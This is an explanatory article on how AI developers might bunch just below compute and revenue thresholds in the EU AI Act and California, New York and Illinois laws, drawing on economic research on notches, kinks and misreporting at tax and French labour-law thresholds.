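# Bunching and gaming below regulatory thresholds for AI models

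## Which lines do AI laws draw, and what changes when a developer crosses one?

Many AI laws apply their heavier duties only to models or companies above a threshold, usually an amount of computation used to train a model or a developer's yearly revenue. Tax, labour and banking law have worked this way for decades, and economists often find more firms just below a threshold than they would expect from a smooth distribution of sizes, a pattern they call bunching. Some of these firms actually stay smaller to avoid the extra duties, while others change only the figure they report. AI developers have similar reasons to stay below a threshold, and some ways of doing so that factories and banks lack, such as building on a model that someone else has trained.

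The EU's AI Act of 2024 draws a line at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication on a computer chip. Two language models offered in the European Union could fall on opposite sides of this line if one took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the other took 1.1 × 10^25, about 22% more.

Both are general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The provider of the smaller model must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. It must also give information to the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and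 publish a summary of the training content. If the provider is based outside the EU, it also needs a representative in the EU.

The European Commission's online guidance lists a second group of duties for the larger model. Its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model by standardised methods that include adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. Systemic risks are those specific to the most capable general-purpose models and serious enough to affect the whole EU market, through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. Models subject to these duties form the systemic-risk tier.

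Crossing the threshold adds more duties for open-source developers than for others. If a model below the threshold is free and open-source, with public parameters, its provider is exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemptions end above 10^25 FLOP, where the whole list of duties applies.

The added duties also start early and continue throughout a model's life. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a reading of the Act that does not bind providers, that life begins with the large pre-training run, the long first stage that builds the model's general abilities. From then on, the provider must continuously assess and reduce systemic risk through development, sale and use. Providers therefore bear part of the cost before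 the model earns any revenue.

A model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to belong in the tier, but its provider can contest this. The provider bears the burden of proof and must normally show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides, and the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to leave a model out of the tier. The Commission can also decide on its own to add a model that is below the line, a power called designation.

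### Estimating training compute

The Commission lets providers choose their method of estimation and describes two. One works from the model's design. For a large dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the usual approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes during training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a training step: roughly two operations per parameter to run a token through the model, and roughly four more to work out how each parameter should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the smaller of the two models above. With the same design, the developer would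 reach the line at about 16.7 trillion tokens and the larger model's total at about 18.3 trillion.

The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is the time they run, in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the average share of that peak they achieve. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% utilisation. They would finish training the smaller model in 26 days and reach 10^25 operations about three days later.

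Neither method is exact, and the Commission asks only that an estimate be accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. The second model in the example lies inside that range. Close to the line, two honest engineers could put the same training run in different tiers, although the Commission does expect providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties. (Which computation belongs in the total at all, for instance whether work on generating training data counts, is a separate matter.)

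Because developers have to book chips long before they use them, the Act requires a provider to estimate its total training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, during training and afterwards, in case the total exceeds the threshold.

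### The EU's two lines and their present status

The Act gives no number for separating general-purpose models from others, so the Commission's guidelines supply an indicative criterion, with a threshold lower than the 10^25 line. The criterion covers models that use more than 10^23 FLOP in training and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this value as typical of models with about a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Its eight reference models range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

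This lower number is only a first test. A system that can only transcribe speech stays outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, while a model below 10^23 FLOP is covered if it proves broadly capable. When the guidelines appeared in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

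Both figures were unchanged in April 2026. The Commission had listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months.

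The Digital Omnibus on AI, the larger revision of the Act that summer, dealt mostly with other matters. In force since 27 July 2026, it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and added two prohibited practices. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended law, counts eleven changes and finds that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force, which suggests that the 10^25 line did not change.

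Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, require corrective measures up to a recall from the market, and impose fines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, confirms the 2026 date. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider just for failing to notify it of a model above the line. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

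### Compute and revenue lines in three American states

California, New York and Illinois set their compute line ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and pair it with a revenue line. California acted first, enacting SB 53 in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

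A frontier developer that crosses only the compute line has fairly light duties. With each new model, it must publish a short transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

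Most of the duties begin when a developer crosses the revenue line. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and review it every year. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

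The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost the same definitions and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Incident reports are due within 72 hours. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's financial regulator and pay a share of the cost of supervision. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is similar and takes effect on the same date, but its heaviest requirements, the framework duty and a yearly independent audit, begin on 1 January 2028. Neither of the other two states requires the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a de facto national standard, since the major developers operate in all three states.

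| Measure | Value | Main duties above the line | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, EU | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute, EU | 10^25 FLOP | The above, plus notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
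| Training compute, three US states | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports, no misleading statements on catastrophic risk | California January 2026; New York and Illinois January 2027 |
| Developer's yearly revenue, three US states, if also above 10^26 | $500 million | The above, plus a safety framework and risk summaries; disclosure statements in New York and Illinois; audits in Illinois | California January 2026; New York January 2027; Illinois January 2027, with framework and audits from January 2028 |

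The revenue line matters more than the list of duties suggests, because in New York and Illinois the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. These penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company that earns $400 million a year and has trained a model above 10^26 operations must still report a critical safety incident, but it does not face these penalties if it fails to. The EU has no equivalent revenue line, so a start-up that crosses 10^25 FLOP enters the same tier as the largest technology company.

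Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models now exceed the American compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The 10^26 figure predates all of these statutes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used it to decide which developers had to report to the federal government, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. California's first attempt at a state law, SB 1047, combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have covered models that took at least $100 million in computing power to train. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

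The sponsors then raised California's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, among other concessions to opponents, according to the same committee's *SB 53* (2025). New York's original threshold combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in compute costs. A 2026 amendment replaced the state's compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

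### Why lawmakers use lines at all

A legislature could instead ask a regulator to judge each model on its dangers. One argument for a high compute threshold is that it exempts universities, individual researchers and most small firms without anyone having to examine them, because training a frontier model costs many millions of dollars. The California legislature stated this aim in SB 53, in a finding that the law should track the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier.

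Compute thresholds are also practical. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal survey, points out that training compute is quantifiable, that developers can estimate it before training, and that others can verify it afterwards. Dangerous abilities are much harder to measure, and a developer may discover them only once the model exists. When the Commission set the 10^23 line, it similarly reasoned that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, which companies can work out without much trouble. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can check.

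The weakness of compute as a threshold is that it tracks capability only roughly and risk even more roughly, and the relationship shifts as training methods improve. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the compute budget about every nine months. At that pace, a result that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take around 6 × 10^23 three years later, far below an unchanged threshold of 10^25. The article therefore recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it.

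Predictability also makes the threshold easier to avoid, because a company that can tell in advance whether a training run will cross 10^25 FLOP can plan one that stays below it. EU law requires companies to make that forecast anyway.

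## Why would a firm stop just short of a line, and how do economists detect it?

A developer that plans a training run slightly above 10^25 FLOP can carry it out and take on the duties of the systemic-risk tier, or cut the run and accept a slightly weaker model. It loses almost nothing by cutting the run, because it will have planned to add compute only until the last addition was worth about as much as it cost. But the extra duties apply in full from the first operation above the line.

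### Notches and kinks

Economists call this kind of threshold a notch. Total cost jumps at a notch, so even slightly exceeding it is expensive. At a kink, only the cost of each additional unit changes. Kleven's (2016) review of the field, *Bunching*, describes a notch as a break in the level of the set of choices open to a person or firm, and a kink as a break in its slope.

Suppose an income tax has a rate of 5% up to 500,000 rupees and 7.5% above that. If the higher rate applies only to income above 500,000, the threshold is a kink, and someone who earns 501,000 pays 75 rupees instead of 50 on the last 1,000. If the higher rate applies to the whole income of anyone who earns more than 500,000, the threshold is a notch. Earning 501,000 instead of 500,000 then cuts take-home pay from 475,000 to 463,425.

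Lawmakers sometimes turn a notch into a kink. In 2009 the United States offered an $8,000 tax credit to first-time home buyers with incomes up to $75,000, or $150,000 for couples. According to *Buenas Notches*, an article on notches in tax law, the 2010 extension withdrew the credit gradually as income rose, which replaced the notch with kinks. The compute and revenue thresholds for AI in Europe and the United States are notches. A levy on each operation beyond 10^25 would create a kink instead.

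People respond more strongly to notches than to kinks. At a kink, people whose earnings do not respond to tax rates have no reason to change what they earn. At the notch in the example, even they should cut their earnings to 500,000 rupees if they earn between that and about 513,500, because they would take home more money and have more free time. Economists call this range of earnings the dominated range.

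Some people with higher incomes also move down, because the part of the extra pay they would keep is not worth the extra work. The marginal buncher is the person who finds the threshold and the best income above it equally attractive. Everyone who would otherwise have earned more than the threshold but less than the marginal buncher moves down to the threshold. This leaves a spike at the threshold and an empty range just above it. A kink produces a spike without an empty range, because people further up also reduce their incomes a little and fill that range.

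### A worked example at 10^25 FLOP

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of which AI developers would stop at a compute threshold. Assume a model's value grows with the logarithm of its training compute, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Let K be the cost of the compute needed to reach the threshold and F the cost of complying with the duties above it. Suppose that, without the law, the developer would train at x times the threshold.

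A developer adds compute until the next unit is worth what it costs. If that happens at x times the line, the value of compute must equal xK times its logarithm, plus a constant. Stopping at the line therefore sacrifices xK ln x in value, but saves (x − 1)K in computing costs and F in compliance. The developer stops there when the sacrifice is smaller than the savings, or

K(x ln x − x + 1) < F

The developer for whom the two sides are equal is the marginal buncher.

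| Compliance cost F | Largest planned run that stops at the line |
|---|---|
| 1% of K | 1.14 times the line |
| 10% of K | 1.48 times the line |
| Equal to K | 2.72 times the line |
| 14 times K | 10 times the line |

Even duties that cost little to meet produce some bunching, because a developer that wanted 10% more compute than the line allows loses only about 0.5% of K by stopping short. The loss grows roughly with the square of the distance between the line and the compute the developer wanted, so quadrupling a small compliance cost F only doubles the range of developers that stop.

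If F is a tenth of K, no training run should end between 10^25 and 1.48 × 10^25 FLOP. The model of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP described earlier would fall in this range, so its developer would do better to cut compute by 9%.

### How large are the two costs?

The hardware formula gives K. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI training, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation it performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million H100-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour, K is about $17 million. The European Commission, drawing on 2024 research by Epoch AI, likewise estimates that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

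K also falls as computing gets cheaper, while the duties stay the same. If F starts at a tenth of K and the price of compute then halves, the range of developers that stop at the line extends to 1.70 times the line, up from 1.48.

Estimates of F are scarcer. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of total investment per model for models between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The think tank called these costs negligible and argued for stricter duties starting at 10^24 FLOP. The estimate predates the final Act and is based on the European Parliament's draft, the most demanding version then under negotiation.

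If total investment were no larger than K, these percentages would mean that only developers planning runs no more than 4% to 17% above the line would stop at it. Total investment presumably also includes staff, data and experiments, and if it is three times K, the upper figure rises to about 30%.

Any such figure warrants caution. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls estimates of what AI laws will cost "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the cost of two American rules, and they gave much higher figures than the official ones. This is weak evidence about the true cost, but it shows how far estimates can diverge.

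F includes more than paperwork. A developer may also fear a delayed release, the disclosure of technical details to a regulator, or a fine. F is smaller for a company that already has a model in the upper tier, because it has already written procedures and hired evaluators and can reuse much of that work for the next model. The incentive to stop short should therefore be strongest for a company crossing the line for the first time with a model only slightly above it.

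### Large developers, competition and reputation

A developer that wants to train at 100 times the line has no reason to stop there. The bracket in the formula then equals about 361, so with K at $17 million, compliance would have to cost more than $6 billion before a run at the line became the better choice. A fixed line can therefore cause bunching among developers whose plans are close to it without affecting the largest developers.

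The logarithmic assumption also treats quality as something that declines gradually, whereas customers may simply buy the best model available. A developer that falls just behind a rival could then lose a large contract or an investor all at once. If S is this additional loss, the condition becomes

K(x ln x − x + 1) + S < F

With K at $17 million, F at $1.7 million and S at $1 million, only developers planning up to about 1.3 times the line would stop, instead of 1.48. If S exceeds F, none would stop. Competition can also encourage stopping, since a developer loses little by stopping if its closest rivals do too.

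Reputation also affects S. If buyers take being in the upper tier as a sign that a model is advanced or well supervised, a developer that stays below the line gives up that benefit, which raises S. S falls if buyers see the upper tier as a sign of danger.

Tax economists have studied a similar problem under the name "career concerns." Someone may accept earnings just above a tax notch, even though they take home less than they would at the notch, because higher earnings this year lead to better wages later. Waseem, in *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*, finds that such prospects shrink this "dominated range" of earnings but do not remove it. Immediately above the notch, the tax increase outweighs the tiny future benefit of earning slightly more.

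The American revenue threshold closely resembles this case. Suppose crossing $500 million costs a developer $2 million in compliance. With revenue of $501 million, it has less money left than it would at $500 million, even if the extra sales cost nothing to make. But a company whose revenue doubles every year would have to turn away customers to stay below the threshold, and would probably lose their later business too. The threshold is likely to affect such a company's planning for a few months at most.

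### Measuring the spike and the gap

To detect bunching, economists have to estimate how many firms or people would be near the threshold if it did not exist. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, developed the standard method for notches, using income tax records from Pakistan.

Economists sort the observations into narrow bins by size and count each bin. They then fit a smooth polynomial curve to the counts, leaving out the bins around the threshold that bunching may have distorted. Extending the curve across the omitted bins gives their predicted counts. Excess mass is the number of observations above the prediction just below the threshold, and missing mass is the shortfall just above the threshold.

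The lower edge of the omitted range is usually visible in a graph, but the upper edge is not, because the gap fades out gradually. Kleven and Waseem therefore start close to the threshold and move the upper edge outwards, refitting the curve each time, until the missing mass equals the excess mass. The two must be equal because everyone in the spike came from above the threshold. To measure statistical uncertainty, they repeat the procedure on many artificial samples, made by reshuffling the errors of the fitted curve.

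An invented set of firms shows the result:

| Size, % of threshold | Predicted firms | Observed firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 90–100 | 95 | 240 | +145 |
| 100–110 | 90 | 20 | −70 |
| 110–120 | 85 | 40 | −45 |
| 120–130 | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| 130–140 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The excess mass is 145 firms, which matches the missing mass between 100% and 130% of the threshold. The curve predicts about 92 firms per bin at the threshold, so the spike holds about 1.6 bins' worth of extra firms. This means the firms' response extends, on average, to about 16% above the threshold.

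Round numbers complicate the measurement. Self-employed Pakistanis often reported incomes in multiples of 5,000 or 10,000 rupees, and lawmakers tend to set thresholds at round numbers too. Suzuki warns in *Bunching Estimation and Its Theoretical and Empirical Progress* that ignoring this rounding can lead economists to overestimate the response to a tax. They usually correct for it by estimating how many extra observations appear at other round numbers and subtracting them. The 10^25 threshold for AI is also a round number, and developers may well choose or report round compute figures for reasons unrelated to the law.

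The spike may also be blurred. A developer that trusts its compute estimate only to within 30% might aim for 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP to be sure the true total stays below 10^25. Its model would then fall well below the line and look like any other model of that size. *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting* (Lu, Wang and Xie, 2024) extends the bunching method to such diffuse responses at kinks, and to misreporting.

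### Why some firms stay in the empty range

In practice the range above a notch is rarely empty. In Pakistan, about 90% of wage earners in the dominated ranges stayed there, as did 50–80% of the self-employed, although all of them could have had more money and more leisure. Economists attribute this to frictions, such as people not knowing about the threshold, being unable to change their hours, or finding the adjustment too much trouble.

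*Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020) covers 40 years of British income tax and social security contributions. It finds that fewer than a quarter of employees bunched at notches where doing so would have raised both their consumption and their leisure. At kinks, company owner-managers and the self-employed bunched, but people with only employment income did not.

Kleven and Waseem use the people left in the dominated range to correct for frictions. If that range runs from 100% to 110% of the threshold in the invented example, 20 of the 90 predicted firms remain, or 22%. The observed excess mass of 145 therefore reflects the response of only 78% of firms, and would have been about 186 without frictions. In Pakistan, the same correction implies that bunching among wage earners would have been ten times as large without frictions. The number of people in the dominated ranges slowly declined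 over the years studied, so early data may understate the long-run response.

AI developers also face frictions, since they book chips and hire staff long before a training run ends. But they can stop a run after a chosen number of tokens, so they can control training compute more finely than most employees can control their salaries.

The correction is hard to apply to compute. Economists can tell from a tax schedule exactly which incomes are dominated, but a training run just above 10^25 FLOP is a mistake only if the extra compute is worth less to the developer than its price plus F, and outsiders do not know how much it is worth.

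### Real responses and reporting responses

Economists cannot tell from a spike in the data alone how firms stayed below a threshold. A French company that wants to stay below a 50-employee threshold can hire fewer people (a real response) or report fewer people than it employs (a reporting response). Similarly, an AI developer can train less or produce a lower estimate for the same training run.

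*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010), the study that established the method, used US tax returns and found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, but only among the self-employed. This pattern suggests misreporting, and a simple model of tax evasion could account for it. The study also found bunching at the income where people start to owe tax, but none at any other kink.

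Waseem's thesis separates real changes from misreporting by looking at a threshold where companies gain little from real changes. Companies in Pakistan owed the higher of 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover. The tax switched from one to the other where profit was 1.43% of turnover, and many companies reported almost exactly that. Below this point, inflating costs no longer reduced the tax bill, so companies that exaggerated their costs had a reason to stop there.

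Real changes in production could not explain the spike, so the bunching had to come mainly from false reporting. Even if a 1% change in the return to output led companies to change their output by 1%, their profit rate would shift by less than 0.01 percentage points, while each bar in the graph was about 0.2 points wide. According to the thesis, taxing turnover instead of profit reduced evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

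For AI, an outsider could compare developers' reported compute with independent estimates. A spike just below the threshold should appear in both sets of figures if developers used less compute, but only in the reported figures if they just lowered their estimates. The independent estimates would have to be fairly precise, because the EU allows a 30% margin for honest errors.

### Does the size of the spike show how responsive firms are?

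Economists usually want the elasticity, which for income tax is the percentage by which income changes when the share people keep of an extra dollar changes by 1%. They can use it to predict the effect of a different tax rate. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) argue in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that economists cannot estimate the elasticity from bunching at a single threshold without further assumptions.

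The size of the spike depends on two unknowns, how far people are willing to move and how many would have wanted to be just above the threshold anyway. A small move by many people and a large move by few can produce the same spike, so its size alone cannot determine either unknown. For a kink, Blomquist and colleagues prove that any positive elasticity fits the observed incomes perfectly, given a suitable distribution of preferences. For a notch, the width of the empty range could in theory reveal the elasticity, but real data seldom contain a truly empty range.

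Simulations show that the standard bunching method can misestimate elasticity. For simulated taxpayers with a true elasticity of 0.2, the method gave 0.192 when preferences were spread evenly around the kink, but 0.598 when they were concentrated there. Adding random errors to people's choices reduced the estimates roughly tenfold.

Results from real data were also fragile. For the 1960s tax returns that Saez had used, the estimated elasticity rose from 0.088 to 0.390 as Blomquist and colleagues widened the band of incomes around the kink from $1,000 to $4,000 on each side. When they assumed only that the distribution of preferences stays between its values at the two edges of the band, the elasticity could be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.144 with the narrow band and from 0 to 1.516 with the wide one.

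Despite this objection, Blomquist and colleagues accept that if preferences are spread smoothly, a spike exactly at a kink shows that some people reacted to it. That may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether developers avoid a line at all, but not for one who wants to predict how many would avoid a different line, or the same line with heavier duties.

Predictions also depend on the economic model used to make them. In *Bunching at the Kink*, Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf studied older Americans' spending on prescription drugs, which bunches around a gap in their insurance cover. Several models reproduced this bunching but predicted very different spending under other insurance contracts.

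Defenders of the method reply that assuming a smooth distribution is often reasonable, and that researchers can report how much their results change under weaker assumptions. Suzuki agrees and sees the wide bounds as a test of sensitivity rather than a refutation. The assumption is harder to defend for AI models, because developers that rent similar clusters for similar periods may end up using similar amounts of compute even without a law. There are also few large models, whereas Saez's data contained roughly 86,000 to 100,000 tax returns a year.

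A better solution is to use more data, either from a group that does not face the threshold or from a period when the rules were different. Blomquist and colleagues show that two tax schedules can reveal the elasticity if people's preferences stay the same under both. If the Commission moved the 10^25 line, researchers could check whether the spike moved with it. They would still have to separate the effect of the new line from other things that changed developers' plans in the meantime, such as cheaper chips and better training methods.

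## What happens at size cut-offs in other industries?

Economists have looked for bunching at cut-offs in company headcount, share value, bank assets, reported revenue, the price of mergers and the design of cars, and they usually find some. Firms differ greatly in how they stay on the favourable side of a cut-off, and estimates of the damage to the economy range from almost nothing to several percent of GDP.

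### French firms at 50 employees

Until France softened the rules in 2019, a firm that reached 50 employees had to set up and fund a works council, where elected staff representatives meet management. It also had to create a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and send the labour ministry monthly details of its employment contracts. Dismissing ten or more people at once became more expensive too.

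In 2000, 416 French manufacturers had exactly 49 employees and only 160 had 50. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used this drop to estimate the cost of the rules that apply from 50 employees. They had the tax returns of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and focused on the roughly 200,000 in manufacturing.

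Firm sizes usually follow a power law, so a plot of the number of firms against their size forms a straight line when both scales are logarithmic. French manufacturers follow such a line up to about 46 employees. The count then rises above the line until 49 and falls well below it at 50. From about 59 employees, the count follows a lower line with the same slope.

The lower level shows that the rules' cost grows with every employee. Such a cost makes all firms above the threshold smaller, which lowers the whole upper part of the line. A fixed cost alone would make firms bunch below 50 and leave a gap above it, but it would not shift the rest of the line down. From the size of the shift, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules act like a 2.3% tax on labour.

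The estimated fixed part of the cost was negative, a saving equal to 94% of one worker's annual pay, perhaps because firms that must collect detailed staff records also learn to organise work better. Together, the two parts cost a firm with 50 employees about a fifth of one average salary a year.

The estimates pass a simple check. Growing from 49 to 59 workers would cost a firm about €13,900 a year under the rules and, judging by accounting data, earn it about €13,500 more. The firm should therefore be almost indifferent to growing, as the theory predicts for the marginal buncher. However, the 2.3% tax estimate is sensitive to how quickly a manager's effectiveness is assumed to decline as a firm grows. Under the other values that Garicano and colleagues tried, the estimate ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%.

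### Who pays for the French threshold?

If wages could fall freely, the French rules would cost 1.3% of GDP. Almost all of this is the time and money that firms spend on compliance, which the calculation treats as pure waste. The output lost because people work in the wrong firms is only 0.02% of GDP.

But France has a high minimum wage and strong unions, so wages cannot fall freely. If they fall by only 70% as much as they would in a flexible market, the loss rises to 3.4% of GDP and about 140,000 jobs disappear. Workers lose most, followed by large firms. Small firms gain because they are exempt from the rules and can pay lower wages, since the rules reduce demand for labour.

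These totals leave out any benefit from works councils or safety committees. Garicano and colleagues reasoned that workers who valued them would accept lower pay in firms with more than 50 employees, but found no drop in wages there. They conceded that the rules might help people other than these workers, for example if fewer accidents meant lower public health spending.

Gourio and Roys, in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, fitted a different model to the same threshold and found a much smaller cost. They assumed that a firm pays a one-off cost the first time it reaches 50 employees, and a payroll tax whenever it is above the threshold. They estimated the one-off cost at about a year's salary for an average employee and the tax at 0.04%.

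The two results conflict because a one-off cost can explain the spike in firms with 49 employees without a large yearly tax. Garicano and colleagues object that firms that had passed 50 employees in the previous five years still bunch at 49, even though they would already have paid any one-off cost.

The threshold may also discourage firms from developing new products. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *The impact of regulation on innovation*, found that the share of innovating firms falls sharply just below 50 employees. Firms there also innovate less in response to new demand, presumably because success would make them grow past the threshold. They estimate that the overall effect is 5.8% less innovation across the economy and a welfare loss equivalent to at least 2.3% of consumption.

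### How much of the French pattern is misreporting?

This research relies mainly on headcounts that employers reported on their own tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated the headcounts from social security records, which list the dates and hours of every job. Certified payroll software produces these records, and employers face heavy fines for errors. They used the tax form's exact definition of headcount and found no spike at 49 employees.

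In a policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) also compared declared headcounts with the records firm by firm. Only 10–20% of firms declared the same headcount as the records implied, so ordinary errors were common. But the share that declared too few people jumped from about 50% to 70% where the true headcount reached 50. Firms with 50 employees tended to leave out one person, firms with 51 left out two, and so on, so they declared 49 more regularly than careless counting would explain.

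Employers could do this because hardly anyone could check. The labour code counts full-time equivalents over many months, which a union outside the firm cannot calculate. The figure on the tax return is often the only public one, and employers face no tax penalty for getting it wrong.

Whether the law took effect depended on the headcount that firms declared. The share of firms with a works council a year later rose from about 25% to 60% where declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed where true headcount passed 49. Profit-sharing followed the same pattern.

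Firms that under-declared their size grew as fast as firms of similar true size that did not. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that the threshold may have had little effect on real growth. They also conclude that the estimate of 3.4% of GDP is probably too high, because it assumes all firms above the threshold obey the law.

Garicano and colleagues doubted that misreporting mattered much, since employers risked fines and prison and the state had 2,190 inspectors. They also found signs of real adjustment at firms just below 50 employees, where employees worked about 3.6% more hours a year and firms invested more per worker. Under-declaring alone could produce part of this pattern, because dividing a firm's investment by too few workers overstates investment per worker.

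Garicano and colleagues obtained similar cost estimates from social security data, since the estimates depend mostly on the downward shift in the firm-size distribution beyond the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues see no such shift in their rebuilt headcounts, which include short and poorly paid jobs. One of Garicano and colleagues' measures omits almost a quarter of jobs, mostly of these kinds. The spike at 49 employees therefore looks like mostly a reporting response, and the cost to firms well above the threshold remains in dispute.

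A business could also stay below 50 by splitting into two companies with 25 employees each. Splitting cannot explain the whole spike in the tax data, because the spike also appears among independent firms. But the spike is weaker when Garicano and colleagues add up the employees of all the subsidiaries in each corporate group, which suggests that some groups do split their staff.

### Thresholds without a visible spike

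Economists have found little bunching at labour-law thresholds in Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India, although firms just below them grow more slowly. Overlapping rules, patchy enforcement and poor headcount data may hide how firms respond to the thresholds. France has another threshold at 10 employees, and Garicano and colleagues estimate that it costs firms almost nothing.

Their simulations show that noise can easily hide bunching. Random errors of about 15% in headcount turn the spike at 49 into a broad bulge, and errors of about 50% make it almost impossible to see. The 30% margin that the European Commission allows for estimates of training compute lies between the two.

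A threshold can also do most of its damage far from the line, as Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026) argue in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*. A firm that avoids crossing this year starts next year smaller than it would have been, and the shortfall carries forward. In the simplest version of their model, firms are either small or large. Each year a small firm becomes large with probability q, and a large firm becomes small with probability h. In the long run, the share of large firms is

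q / (q + h)

If the threshold deters a fraction p of the small firms that would otherwise have grown, q falls to (1 − p)q. For example, if q is 2% and h is 8%, 20% of firms are large. If the threshold deters one in five of the firms that would have crossed it, this share eventually falls to 16.7%, a loss of one large firm in six.

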